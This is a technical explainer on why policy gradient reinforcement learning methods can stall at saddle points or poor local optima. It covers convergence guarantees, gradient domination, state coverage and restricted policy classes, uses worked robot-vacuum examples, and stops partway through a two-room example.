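# Local optima in policy gradient reinforcement learning, and why a locally optimal policy may perform poorly or be unsafe

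## Policy gradients and what a local optimum is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Policy gradient methods, one of the field's main families of algorithms, represent the system's behaviour as a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. They change the parameters step by step in the direction that most increases the system's expected reward. Engineers have used these methods to control robots, play video games and, more recently, train large language models to follow instructions and reason.

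A policy gradient method uses only the slope of expected return at its current policy. It can therefore stop at a policy that no small adjustment improves, even if a very different policy would earn far more. On some problems these methods can reach a global optimum, and on others they can fail to reach even a local one, so the common summary that they "converge only to local optima" is not accurate in general.

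### States, actions and return

The *state* of a robot vacuum cleaner is everything relevant to what happens next, including its position, its battery charge and which rooms are still dusty. Its *actions* are the moves it can make, such as driving forward, turning or heading back to the dock. Each action leads to a new state and a reward, perhaps one point per gram of dust collected and a large penalty for running out of charge. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ (gamma) below 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 1 and 10 on three successive steps make a return of 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.

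*The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the standard definitions of two more quantities that are central to the theory. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards when the robot follows its policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return when the robot first takes action a, regardless of what the policy would have chosen, and then follows the policy. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the *advantage* of the action. For example, suppose the battery is low and the policy is equally likely to dock or carry on. If docking leads to an average return of 8 and carrying on to an average of 2, then V is 5, and the advantage is +3 for docking and −3 for carrying on.

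Q rates an action by the return expected if the robot follows its *current* policy afterwards. Carrying on may score only 2 because the robot is still bad at finding its way home on a low battery. If it had learned to do that, the same action might score 12. This dependence on the current policy causes much of the trouble with local optima.

### The policy gradient theorem

Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and θ (theta) for the parameters that set it, which in current practice are often the weights of a neural network. J(θ) is the expected return from the start of an episode. Lehmann counts as a policy gradient algorithm any method that learns by repeating the update

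θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ),

where the gradient ∇J(θ) lists how fast J changes with each parameter, and α is a step size.

Computing that gradient looks difficult, because a change in θ has two effects. It alters what the robot does in each state, and it also alters which states the robot gets into later, which depends on the layout of a flat that the algorithm knows nothing about. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*, showed how to write the gradient in a form that an algorithm can estimate from experience. In current notation their policy gradient theorem reads

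∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a) ].

E is an average over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs. It weights each state by its *occupancy*, the discounted share of time that the policy spends there, and each action by its probability under the policy. The factor ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log probability of action a in state s fastest, and Q(s, a) scales the update in that direction. The constant 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, and it appears because occupancies are shares that add up to 1.

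The formula is useful because it contains no derivative of the occupancy and no model of the flat. The robot can estimate the gradient by running its policy, recording what it did and adding up the rewards that followed. But a state with zero occupancy contributes nothing to the gradient, however much reward is available there.

An algorithm may also subtract from Q any number that depends only on the state. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the action probabilities always sum to 1, and a well-chosen number reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. If that number is V(s), the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), replaces Q.

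This report refers to three algorithms repeatedly. REINFORCE (Ronald Williams, 1992) runs whole episodes and estimates Q for each action using the return that followed it. PPO (proximal policy optimization, 2017) takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience, but removes the incentive to move an action's probability any further once it is too far from its old value. GRPO (group relative policy optimization, 2024), which DeepSeek researchers introduced for language models, samples several answers to the same question and scores each against the group's average, so it needs no separate estimate of V.

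### The gradient of a one-step softmax policy

The theorem takes its simplest form when there is one state, one choice and then the end. Give each action a its own parameter θ_a and make the action probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the parameters:

π(a) = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b).

This is a *softmax policy*. If action b earns reward r(b), the expected reward is J = Σ_b π(b) r(b). A small increase in θ_a raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding up gives

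∂J/∂θ_a = π(a) · (r(a) − J).

An action becomes more likely if its reward is above the current average and less likely if it is below. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula for problems with many states and steps, except that the advantage replaces r(a) − J and the result is multiplied by the occupancy of the state and the constant 1/(1 − γ).

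The factor π(a) scales the correction by how often the policy already takes the action. For example, suppose three actions earn 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that picks each with probability 1/3 has J = 0.5, and its derivative for the best action is 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.17. A policy with probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 also has J = 0.5, so it falls short of the best possible reward by the same 0.5, but its derivative for the best action is only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, about 33 times smaller.

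In a one-step problem, a softmax policy with finite parameters gives every action a probability π(a) above zero, so the gradient can vanish only if all the rewards are equal. The problem therefore has no poor stationary points, although progress can be slow in regions where the policy performs poorly.

### Stationary points, saddle points and optima

Longer problems can have real resting places, and another constructed example shows the different kinds. Suppose the vacuum cleaner reaches two junctions in succession and turns left or right at each. Two right turns lead to a dusty kitchen worth 10 points, two left turns to a clean hallway worth 1, and a mixture to a closed door worth nothing. The robot has no record of its first turn when it makes the second. Let the parameters be the two probabilities of turning right, p at the first junction and q at the second, and ignore discounting. The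 expected return is

J = 10pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

with slope 11q − 1 in the direction of p and 11p − 1 in the direction of q.

A *stationary point* is a policy at which no small change of the parameters improves the objective to first order. Here p = q = 1/11 is a stationary point because both slopes are zero, and its return is about 0.91. It is also a *saddle point*, a stationary point from which the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. Raising p and q together improves the return, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount reduces it.

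A *local optimum* is a policy at least as good as every policy near it in parameter space. Always turning left (p = q = 0) is a local optimum with a return of 1, because an occasional right turn at either junction mostly leads to the closed door. The *global optimum* is the best policy in the *policy class*, the set of policies that the chosen parameters can express. In this example, the global optimum is to always turn right, which has a return of 10, so the *optimality gap* between the two policies is 9 points. If the class is too small to express any good policy, its global optimum may be a bad policy.

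The policy that training reaches depends on the starting policy. The *basin of attraction* of an optimum is the set of starting policies from which training ends there. If the steps are small, the always-left policy attracts every start with p + q below 2/11, about one in sixty of all possible starts. A robot that begins by choosing at random learns to reach the kitchen, but one that begins with a 5% chance of turning right at each junction ends up in the hallway. For the second robot, Q for turning right first is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, while Q for turning left first is 0.95. Turning left first is therefore better given what this robot does at the next junction, so the gradient correctly favors it and leads away from the better policy.

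A *plateau* is a region where the gradient is so small that training appears to have stopped, although better policies can be reached. The softmax policy with probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 is near a plateau. A plateau is hard to tell from a local optimum by the training curve alone, because both look like a flat line.

### Why the objective is not concave

Some optimisation problems have no suboptimal local optima. A function is *concave* if, for any two points, its value at their midpoint is at least the average of its values at the two points. Every stationary point of a concave function is a global maximum, so a method that only climbs cannot get stuck at a lower point.

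Expected return lacks this property even in very small problems. Agarwal and colleagues prove this with an example in which the agent is rewarded only if it makes the right choice in each of two successive states, so the expected reward is the product of the probabilities of the two right choices. If the right action in each state has parameter log 3 and the alternative has parameter 0, the softmax formula gives each right action a probability of 3/4. Reversing the sign of every parameter lowers that probability to 1/4. Midway between the two settings, all parameters are zero and every action has probability 1/2.

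| Policy | Needed action, first state | Needed action, second state | Expected share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/16 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Midway | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/16 |

The midway policy earns 4/16, which is less than 5/16, the average of 9/16 and 1/16. A concave objective would have given it at least 5/16. The objective is not concave because the probabilities of successive decisions multiply, so improving at the second step increases the expected return more for an agent that is already good at the first. The softmax function is not the cause, because the results are the same when the parameters are the probabilities themselves.

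Non-concavity removes a general guarantee against bad local optima, but a given problem may still have none. In this example, raising either probability always helps as long as both lie strictly between 0 and 1, so gradient ascent leads to the best policy from every such start. The junction example is also non-concave, and it does have a bad local optimum.

### What general theory guarantees

Little can be proved about optimizing an objective known only to be smooth and non-concave. Finding its global optimum is NP-hard in general, as Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, so nobody has an efficient method that covers every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. (The "global convergence" in their title means convergence from any starting point, not convergence to the global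 optimum.) Ordinary policy gradient methods are still guaranteed to approach stationary points, a result that Agarwal and colleagues call the "folklore guarantee".

Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence result for tasks without a fixed end. It requires bounded rewards, log probabilities that vary smoothly with the policy's parameters, and gradient estimates that are right on average. Cutting every run off at the same length would bias the estimates by leaving out later rewards, so their algorithm stops each run at a random time. A run is still going at step t with probability γ^(t/2), and the algorithm weights the reward at that step by another γ^(t/2), which together give exactly the discount γ^t. If the step sizes also shrink at a suitable pace, the parameters converge to stationary points with probability 1. The number of updates needed to bring the expected squared length of the gradient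 below ε grows no faster than 1/ε².

Convergence to a stationary point is weaker than convergence to a local optimum, because a stationary point may be a saddle. Sutton and colleagues nevertheless claimed in their abstract to prove convergence "to a locally optimal policy", and later analyses used similar wording. Zhang and colleagues reviewed such claims in work on policy gradients with function approximation and found that the underlying theory did not support them for arbitrary starting points. The theory guarantees local optimality only if training begins close to a local optimum and a further assumption holds. Other papers had proved that each update improves the policy, but this does not establish that the policy reaches a local optimum. As of 2019, it was an open question whether policy gradient methods converge to local optima from any starting point.

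Their modified algorithm takes a larger step at regular intervals. At a saddle point the true gradient is zero, but an estimate from sampled episodes still has random error, and some of that error points along a direction in which the objective curves upward. The larger steps amplify this error enough to move the parameters away from the saddle point.

For this to work, there must always be some noise in the direction of escape, and two conditions ensure this. The first is that all rewards have the same sign and stay away from zero, so that Q, which multiplies every term of the estimate, cannot vanish. A designer can arrange this by adding a constant to every reward. In a task that never ends, the constant raises the return of every policy equally and does not change their ranking. If episodes can end early, however, a fixed bonus per step rewards the system for prolonging them. The second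 condition is that moving the parameters in any direction changes the action probabilities by at least some minimum amount. Zhang and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy with common policies, but the softmax policy described earlier does not satisfy it without modification, because adding the same number to all its parameters leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

Under these conditions, the modified algorithm reaches, with high probability, a point where the gradient is nearly zero and no direction curves upward by more than a small amount. Calling that point a local optimum also requires assuming that every saddle has at least one direction of strict upward curvature. The proven bound on the number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε⁹, so a tenfold gain in precision multiplies it by about a billion. Such bounds are usually far from tight, so this one is better read as evidence that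 the algorithm can escape saddles than as an estimate of how long escape takes.

The paper also reports an experiment on a standard simulated task in which a controller swings up a pendulum and holds it upright. The policy was a small neural network, and the authors shifted the reward so that it was always negative. Over 30 runs, the algorithm with enlarged steps earned higher returns than either REINFORCE or the unmodified version. When the authors added 10 to every reward, so that some rewards were positive and others negative, the enlarged-step algorithm's returns fell and varied more between runs, which fits the theory. The authors suggest that different runs may have ended at different saddles or other stationary points, but they infer this from the returns, and one small task cannot show how often saddles hold training back.

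### "Converges only to local optima"

In several well-understood settings, policy gradient methods converge to a global optimum even though the objective is non-concave. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every action in every state, given exact gradients, a small enough step size and a starting distribution that includes every state. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, identify structural properties of decision problems that also guarantee this convergence.

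Saying that ordinary policy gradient methods converge to a local optimum can overstate what has been proved. The general proof guarantees only a stationary point, and only in the limit of infinite training. Real training stops after a finite number of steps and may spend all of them on a plateau. The gradient can also be zero at a poor policy. Agarwal and colleagues note that if only a few states carry reward, a policy that never visits them has zero gradient, however much return it misses. If all the neighbouring policies miss the reward too, the policy is a local optimum by definition, because it is at least as good as everything around it.

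Being a local optimum also doesn't guarantee any minimum level of performance. Zhang and colleagues remark that local optima usually perform reasonably well, sometimes about as well as the global optimum, but their paper doesn't prove this. If the kitchen in the junction example were worth 1,000 points instead of 10, always turning left would still be a local optimum with a return of 1. Its basin would shrink to starting policies whose two probabilities of turning right add up to less than 2/1001, but a robot that started there would end up 999 points short of the global optimum.

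## Problems with no bad local optima

Some non-concave objectives have no suboptimal stationary points, so gradient ascent cannot settle at a poor policy, although it may take a long time to reach a good one. In *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, Bhandari and Russo explain when objectives have this property by comparing policy gradient methods with policy iteration, an older algorithm that solves a long decision problem as a series of one-period problems.

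### The one-period problem

Policy iteration computes the Q-function of its current policy π, switches to the action with the highest Q in each state, and repeats with the new policy. Each switch is a *policy improvement* step. The new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and strictly better in at least one unless the old policy was already optimal.

An improvement step is equivalent to choosing a new policy π′ that maximises

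F(π′) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) Q(s, a),

where d(s) is the occupancy of state s under the current policy π. F measures how well the agent does on average if it follows π′ for a single period and then goes back to π for good. Both d and Q belong to π and stay fixed while π′ varies, which makes F much simpler than the expected return.

The policy gradient theorem implies that, at π′ = π, the gradient of F equals the gradient of expected return, up to the constant factor 1/(1 − γ). A policy that is a stationary point of expected return is therefore also a stationary point of its own one-period problem. The two objectives can differ considerably away from π, but the argument uses only their gradients at π.

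### Two conditions that rule out bad stationary points

The main result, Theorem 1, rests on two conditions, together with some smoothness requirements and a suitable choice of starting states.

One condition is *closure under policy improvement*. For every policy in the class, the class must also contain a policy that takes the full improvement step by choosing a highest-Q action in every state. A class can be closed without containing all possible policies. However, a class that contains an optimal policy can still have a bad local optimum, as Bhandari and Russo show with a two-state example.

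The other condition is that the one-period problem has no suboptimal stationary points, whichever policy in the class it starts from.

If both conditions hold and training stops at a stationary point π, then π is also a stationary point of F. Since F has no suboptimal stationary points, no policy in the class has a higher F than π. Because the class is closed under policy improvement, it contains the policy produced by a full improvement step, which has the highest F of any policy. So π also attains this maximum, and therefore takes only actions with the highest Q in every state it visits.

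Finally, the occupancy of a state is at least (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there, so if episodes can start anywhere, π visits every state. Policy iteration then could not improve π in any state, so by a classical result of dynamic programming, π is optimal among all policies, including those outside the class.

The forgetful robot at the two junctions does not meet the closure condition. Improving its always-left policy would require turning right at the second junction after a right turn and left after a left turn, and the robot cannot do both with a single value of q. The one-period problem itself has no bad local optima, because F is linear in p and q.

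### Finite problems and linear-quadratic control

Both conditions are easy to check when there are finitely many states and actions and the parameters are the action probabilities. The class contains every stochastic policy, so it is closed. F is linear in the probabilities π′(a|s), so it has no suboptimal stationary points. The conclusion holds for any rewards and rules for moving between states, as long as the starting states are suitable.

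An optimal policy usually gives some actions a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax policy reaches only as its parameters go to infinity. Bhandari and Russo note that the objective then typically has no stationary points, so Theorem 1 is not useful here. They add a penalty for near-deterministic policies, which keeps the optimum at finite parameters. Agarwal and colleagues prove convergence for softmax policies without a penalty by tracking what happens as the parameters diverge.

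*Linear-quadratic control* is a standard model of keeping a system close to a target. The state s and the action a are lists of real numbers, so there are infinitely many of each, and the next state is As + Ba for fixed matrices A and B. Each period incurs a cost that is quadratic in s and a, and the aim is to minimise the total discounted cost. The usual policy class is very restricted, containing only linear policies a = θs, where the matrix θ holds the parameters.

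Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent reaches the global optimum even though the total cost is not a convex function of θ. Their proof uses formulas specific to linear systems. Bhandari and Russo instead use the two general conditions to show that there are no bad stationary points.

A constructed example with one dimension shows how. A robot vacuum cleaner is trying to follow a line along a wall. Its distance from the line is s, it makes a sideways correction a, and its next distance is s + a. Each period costs s² + a², and γ = 0.9. Suppose the robot corrects a tenth of the error each time, so a = −0.1s. Its total discounted cost from distance s works out at about 3.73s². The improvement step then chooses the correction that minimises

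s² + a² + 0.9 × 3.73 × (s + a)²,

and the answer is a = −0.77s. This is again a fixed fraction of the error, so the improved policy is still linear. The same happens whichever fraction the robot starts with, provided its total cost is finite, so the class is closed. The expression is also a simple quadratic in a with a single minimum, which takes care of the other condition. The improved policy costs about 1.67s², compared with 1.59s² for the best policy, which corrects 59% of the error.

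In the general case, Bhandari and Russo consider the straight line in parameter space from the current θ to its improved version. They show that whenever the current policy is suboptimal, the cost falls at first along this line, so no suboptimal policy can be a stationary point.

The paper proves the case of linear-quadratic control separately because its costs have no upper limit, which puts it outside the formal scope of Theorem 1. Training in this case must start from a *stable* policy, one whose total cost is finite from every state. Small enough gradient steps then keep the policy stable, because each step lowers the cost.

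### Stopping and inventory problems

Selling a house is an optimal stopping problem. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller can accept one and finish or reject it and wait. A threshold policy accepts any offer above a set price, which may depend on market conditions. For any such policy, the improvement step gives another threshold policy, which accepts an offer exactly when it exceeds the expected value of waiting. Bhandari and Russo show that the one-period condition also holds if every price in the allowed range can occur. A half-and-half mixture of two threshold policies is not itself a threshold policy, so proofs that rely on mixing policies don't cover this case.

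Their inventory example uses a weaker condition than closure. A shop has a fixed number of periods to meet random demand, and it pays for ordering stock, holding it and keeping customers waiting. In each period, it orders enough to bring its stock up to that period's target. Theorem 3 covers problems like this, with a fixed end and separate parameters for every period. It requires only that the policy class contain an optimal policy and that the one-period problem have no bad stationary points when the agent acts optimally afterwards.

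The proof works backwards from the last period, where decisions at a stationary point must be optimal because nothing comes after them. Decisions in the second-to-last period are then followed by optimal ones, so they must be optimal too, and so on back to the start. This argument requires training episodes to sometimes begin in the later periods. Theorem 3 does not apply to the forgetful robot, even though the robot has separate parameters for its two junctions, because "optimal" here means optimal from every state, and no single q is right after both a left turn and a right turn.

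### Gradient domination

Theorem 1 applies to exact stationary points, but real training stops at policies where the gradient is only close to zero. These policies are still nearly optimal if the problem satisfies *gradient domination*, which means that the optimality gap of every policy is at most a constant times some measure of the remaining slope.

Bhandari and Russo prove that expected cost inherits gradient domination from the one-period problem when the policy class is closed and the starting states are suitable. For finite problems, Agarwal and colleagues give an explicit inequality. It allows training episodes to start from a different distribution than the one that matters in use. Let μ(s) be the probability that a training episode starts in state s, and let d*(s) be the occupancy of state s under the best policy when episodes start as they will in use. If the parameters are the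 action probabilities themselves, then

optimality gap ≤ D/(1 − γ) × G(π), where D = max_s d*(s)/μ(s).

The left side is the gap in use, while G(π) measures the slope that remains in training. G(π) is the largest value of (π̄ − π) · ∇J(π) over all policies π̄. This product is the gain from moving all the way from π to π̄, as estimated from the gradient. D is the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, the largest ratio, over all states, of the best policy's occupancy of a state to the probability of starting in that state.

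The proof begins with an exact formula for the gap, due to Kakade and Langford (2002). The gap is 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the best policy's actions over the states that the *best* policy visits, where the advantage is measured under the current policy. Replacing the advantage of the best policy's action in each of these states with the highest advantage of any action there therefore gives an upper bound on the gap.

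G(π) also sums these highest advantages, but it weights each state by the current policy's occupancy. Switching from these weights to the earlier ones multiplies the sum by at most the largest ratio of the earlier weights to these. The current policy's occupancy of a state s is at least (1 − γ)μ(s), so this ratio is at most D/(1 − γ).

For example, suppose the best policy for a vacuum cleaner spends 20% of its discounted time in a state where 1% of training episodes start, and no other state has a higher ratio. Then D = 20. With γ = 0.9, the gap is at most 200 times G(π), so the bound guarantees a gap below 1 point only if G(π) is below 0.005.

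Agarwal and colleagues turn the inequality into a bound on training time. With exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, gradient ascent on the action probabilities finds a policy within ε of the optimum after at most about

64γ · (number of states) · (number of actions) · D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

updates. The guarantee applies to the best policy found along the way, which may not be the last one. If the vacuum cleaner has 100 states and 4 actions, the bound for ε = 1 is about nine trillion updates. This is a worst-case figure and a poor forecast of actual training time. Its value is in showing that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided D does not itself blow up.

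The natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient, has a much better bound. For softmax policies with exact gradients, it needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, or 200 in the same example, regardless of D or the number of states and actions. Each update multiplies an action's probability by an exponential of its advantage and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The update does not depend on occupancy, so the policy changes just as quickly in rarely visited states as in common ones. But it requires the exact advantages in every state the algorithm could reach. An algorithm that learns from experience has to estimate them, and its estimates are poor in states it rarely visits.

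### Why training must start in the right places

If the best policy visits a state where no training episode starts, D is infinite and the inequality guarantees nothing. A small change to the junction example shows that the danger is real. Give the robot a memory of its first turn, so that it has separate probabilities of turning right at the second junction: q_R after a right turn and q_L after a left turn. The policy class now contains every policy and is closed. The expected return is

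J = 10 p q_R + (1 − p)(1 − q_L).

Always turning left is still a local optimum. The robot never approaches the second junction from the right, so the slope in the direction of q_R is 10p = 0, and it gets no signal to learn the turn that leads to the kitchen. Until it learns that turn, going right at the first junction earns nothing, while going left earns 1.

Suppose the flat and the rewards stay the same, but one training episode in ten starts at the second junction, as if the robot had just turned right. At the always-left policy, the slope in the direction of q_R becomes 1, so the robot learns by gradient ascent to turn right at the second junction. Once q_R exceeds 1/10, turning right at the first junction is worth more than the 1 point in the hallway, so p begins to rise too. By the end of training, the robot goes to the kitchen.

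Bhandari and Russo prove a similar result for a row of states of any length. The agent always starts at the left end, where the cost is 1 per period. The cost is 2 per period in the states between the ends and 0 at the right end. When the horizon is long enough, the best policy moves right, but always moving left is a local optimum even though the policy class contains every policy. Under that policy, the agent never leaves the first state, so the gradient reflects only the effect of a single step to the right, which raises the cost.

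In a simulator, a designer can start episodes in many different states. Starting uniformly over n states keeps D at or below n. This is harder with a physical robot, because somebody has to carry it to each starting position and some of the important states may be dangerous.

Problems with more structure can require less coverage. In linear-quadratic control, the starting states only have to vary in every direction of the state space, and don't have to resemble the states that the best policy visits. This is because the cost of any linear policy is a quadratic function of the starting state, so its values in a few directions determine it everywhere. The guarantee weakens if the starting states vary much more in some directions than in others, or if the best policy is barely stable. In the stopping problem, it's enough to draw the starting states from the long-run distribution of offers and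 market conditions under a policy that never accepts an offer.

### When closure holds only approximately

Most practical policy classes are not exactly closed. Theorem 5 of Bhandari and Russo covers classes that are nearly closed. Suppose that, for every policy in the class, the best one-period improvement within the class falls short of the best improvement overall by at most ε, averaged over the states the policy visits. Then every stationary point has a per-period optimality gap of at most Dε/(1 − γ), where the per-period gap is the total discounted gap multiplied by (1 − γ).

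The theorem relaxes only the closure assumption. It still assumes that the one-period problem has no suboptimal stationary points, which is a substantial assumption for a neural network. The bound is also weak for far-sighted agents. With γ = 0.99 it is 100Dε, even though it applies to the average loss per period.

The dependence on the horizon is unnecessary for *state aggregation*, a common kind of approximation that divides the states into groups and makes the policy treat all states in a group alike. Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, defines the error ε of a grouping as the largest difference in Q between two states in the same group, taken over all actions and all policies that respect the grouping. If training episodes can start in every group, then every stationary point is within 2ε per period of the best policy overall.

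The proof begins at a stationary point, where the action chosen for each group has the highest Q on average over the visited states in that group. For any alternative action, the chosen action is therefore at least as good in some state in the group. Each action's Q differs by at most ε between states in the same group, so the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the alternative in any state. Since each decision falls short by at most 2ε, the policy loses at most 2ε per period.

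Russo compares this with *approximate policy iteration*, which estimates the Q-function with one number for each group and action and then switches outright to the actions that look best. Both methods can represent the same policies, so any difference in the outcome comes from the way they search. He constructs a problem in which approximate policy iteration does far worse:

| Result for grouped states | Per-period gap | With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 |
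|---|---|---|
| Earlier bound for stationary points, from Bhandari and Russo | at most Dε/(1 − γ) | at most 100D |
| Russo's bound for stationary points | at most 2ε | at most 2 |
| Approximate policy iteration on Russo's example | at least γε/(4(1 − γ)) | at least 24.75 |

In Russo's example, an agent in a row of states can either stay put, with a penalty that grows with its distance from one end, or move towards that end with no penalty. Each state is grouped with a twin in which staying put earns ε more. Approximate policy iteration averages over the twins, so it overestimates the value of staying in the lower-earning state by ε/2, which is just enough to cancel the advantage of moving. The algorithm ends up alternating forever between two policies, and under both, an agent far from that end moves at most once and then stays put.

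Russo also simulated a version with 200 states. Approximate policy iteration found an optimal policy in its second round, then got worse and began to cycle. Gradient ascent converged to the optimum, so even the bound of 2ε was pessimistic in this case. He shows with another example that weighting states by how often the current policy visits them is not enough to fix approximate policy iteration. If approximate policy iteration uses this weighting and also changes the policy gradually instead of switching outright, it becomes a policy gradient method.

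These results concern only where training could end up. They don't account for noise in the estimated gradients or for training time, which can be long if some groups have a very low starting probability. A poor grouping also makes the bound useless. The forgetful junction robot in effect puts "arrived from the left" and "arrived from the right" into one group. A right turn is worth 0 in one of these states and 10 in the other, so ε is 10. The bound of 2ε is then 20, which cannot exclude the hallway policy because that policy is only 9 points short of the optimum.

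Agarwal and colleagues give a guarantee for *log-linear* policies, which apply a softmax to a weighted sum of features of the state and action. The natural policy gradient approaches the optimum up to an error that depends on how well a linear function of the features can fit the values and how accurately the algorithm estimates that function from data. If a perfect fit is possible and the starting distribution covers the features well, the error goes to zero with more data and more updates. Such a distribution always exists, and the difficulty then depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

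### One controller for many similar systems

Engineers who train a robot in simulation rarely know its exact mass or friction. They commonly use *domain randomization*, which trains a single policy on many simulated systems with different physical properties and minimises its average cost. Averaging can remove the structure that makes a single linear-quadratic problem easy, because the improvement step for one system may be wrong for another. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which gradient descent still reaches the global optimum. This guarantee is useful in practice because there is no known formula for the best controller in this setting.

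Their controllers are linear but can respond to several past states as well as the current one. They show why this matters with a system whose next state is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, where x is the current state and u is the control. The controller does not know which version applies. Without control, both versions grow without limit. No rule of the form u = kx stabilises both, because 1.1 + k and −1.1 + k would both have to lie between −1 and 1. But setting u to −0.21 times the previous state stabilises either version.

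The convergence proof again establishes gradient domination, under two assumptions. The matrices A and B must each differ between systems by less than a threshold, which depends on the length of the controller's memory, the size of the matrices B and the optimal costs. The starting controller must also stabilise every sampled system, at an average cost no more than 8 times the lowest achievable.

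Fujinami and colleagues propose finding such a starting controller by gradually lengthening the memory during training. They acknowledge that the similarity requirement may be stricter than necessary, since it excludes some sets of quite different systems that a single controller could stabilise. They leave open whether it can be relaxed. The theorem also concerns the average cost over the sampled systems, and it extends to the full range of systems the robot might face only if the sample is large enough.

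## Bad local optima caused by restricted policies

A policy class can contain the best possible policy and still have a bad local optimum. This can happen when the class is restricted so that a policy cannot choose its action separately in every state. For example, a robot may lack a sensor that can tell two situations apart, a designer may group similar states to save computation, or several robots may each have to act only on their own observations. In such cases, starting training episodes in the right states is no longer enough to rule out bad local optima.

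### Two rooms and one probability

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* gives a simple example with two states, a left room and a right room. In each period a robot chooses left or right, and its choice determines which room it is in next. Staying in the left room costs 1 per period, staying in the right room costs nothing, and moving between the rooms costs 2. The aim is to minimise the total discounted cost. The robot cannot tell which room it is in, so its policy has a single parameter θ, the probability of choosing right in either room.

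DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, analyse this problem with a discount factor of 0.8 and episodes that start in the left room 60% of the time. The total cost is easy to work out by hand. In the first period, a robot in the left room pays 1 if it stays and 2 if it moves, or 1 + θ on average. A robot in the right room pays 2(1 − θ) on average. Weighted by the starting probabilities, the first period costs

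0.6(1 + θ) + 0.4 × 2(1 − θ) = 1.4 − 0.2θ.

From the second period on, the robot is in the right room with probability θ, because that is the chance that it chose right the period before. It stays in the left room with probability (1 − θ)² and changes rooms with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so each of these periods costs

(1 − θ)² + 2 × 2θ(1 − θ) = 1 + 2θ − 3θ².

The discount weights of the later periods, 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, add up to 4. The total is

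J(θ) = 1.4 − 0.2θ + 4(1 + 2θ − 3θ²) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ².

This curve peaks at θ = 0.325, where the cost is about 6.7. Gradient descent moves downhill, so from any θ below 0.325 it ends at θ = 0, where the robot always chooses left at a cost of 5.4. From any θ above 0.325 it ends at θ = 1, where the robot always chooses right at a cost of 1.2. Always choosing right is the best of all policies, including those that can tell the rooms apart. Gradient descent finds this policy if the robot starts with a 50% chance of choosing right, but not if it starts with a 30% chance, because that chance would have to rise above 65% before the robot did better than always choosing left.

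Using a softmax parameter in place of θ would change the speed of training but not its direction, so the dividing line would stay at 0.325.

### How large the gap can get

The gap between the two ends grows with the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights of the later periods add up to 99 instead of 4, and the same calculation gives

J(θ) = 100.4 + 197.8θ − 297θ².

Always going left now has a cost of 100.4, while always going right still has a cost of 1.2, because the robot incurs a cost at most once, when it changes rooms. The cost peaks at θ = 0.333, so the bad basin still covers a third of the range. As the discount factor approaches 1, the difference in cost between the two policies grows without limit, and the bad basin does not shrink.

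Much of this growth comes from counting more periods. Per period, the gap rises only from 0.84 to 0.99 and cannot exceed 1 in the limit. But the size of the gap depends on the units of cost, since multiplying every cost by 100 multiplies the gap by 100 without moving the basin. Russo's bound for grouped states, which treats the two rooms as one group, allows a gap of up to 4 per period in the original units, so it cannot rule out the bad policy.

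Poor state coverage does not cause the bad optimum either, since training starts in both rooms and the distribution mismatch coefficient is only 2.2. Changing the starting probabilities would not remove it. Even if every episode started in the right room, the cost would rise from θ = 0 at a rate of 6, and the bad basin would only shrink from 0.325 to 0.25. The robot with a memory at the two junctions escaped its trap once some episodes started in a suitable place, but no such place exists for this robot.

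### How a shared probability creates the trap

The slope at θ = 0 shows where the trouble comes from. A robot that always goes left has a total cost of 5 from the left room and 6 from the right room. Suppose it chooses right once and then goes back to always choosing left:

| Current room | Cost of always going left | Cost after one choice of right | Difference | Share of discounted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
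| Left | 5.0 | 6.8 | +1.8 | 92% |
| Right | 6.0 | 4.8 | −1.2 | 8% |

Choosing right once is a mistake in the left room, because the robot incurs a penalty of 2 for moving over and another 2 for coming back, but it is an improvement in the right room, because it postpones the move. The policy gradient averages the two differences by occupancy, which gives 0.92 × 1.8 − 0.08 × 1.2 = 1.56. Multiplying by the constant 1/(1 − γ) = 5 gives the slope of 7.8.

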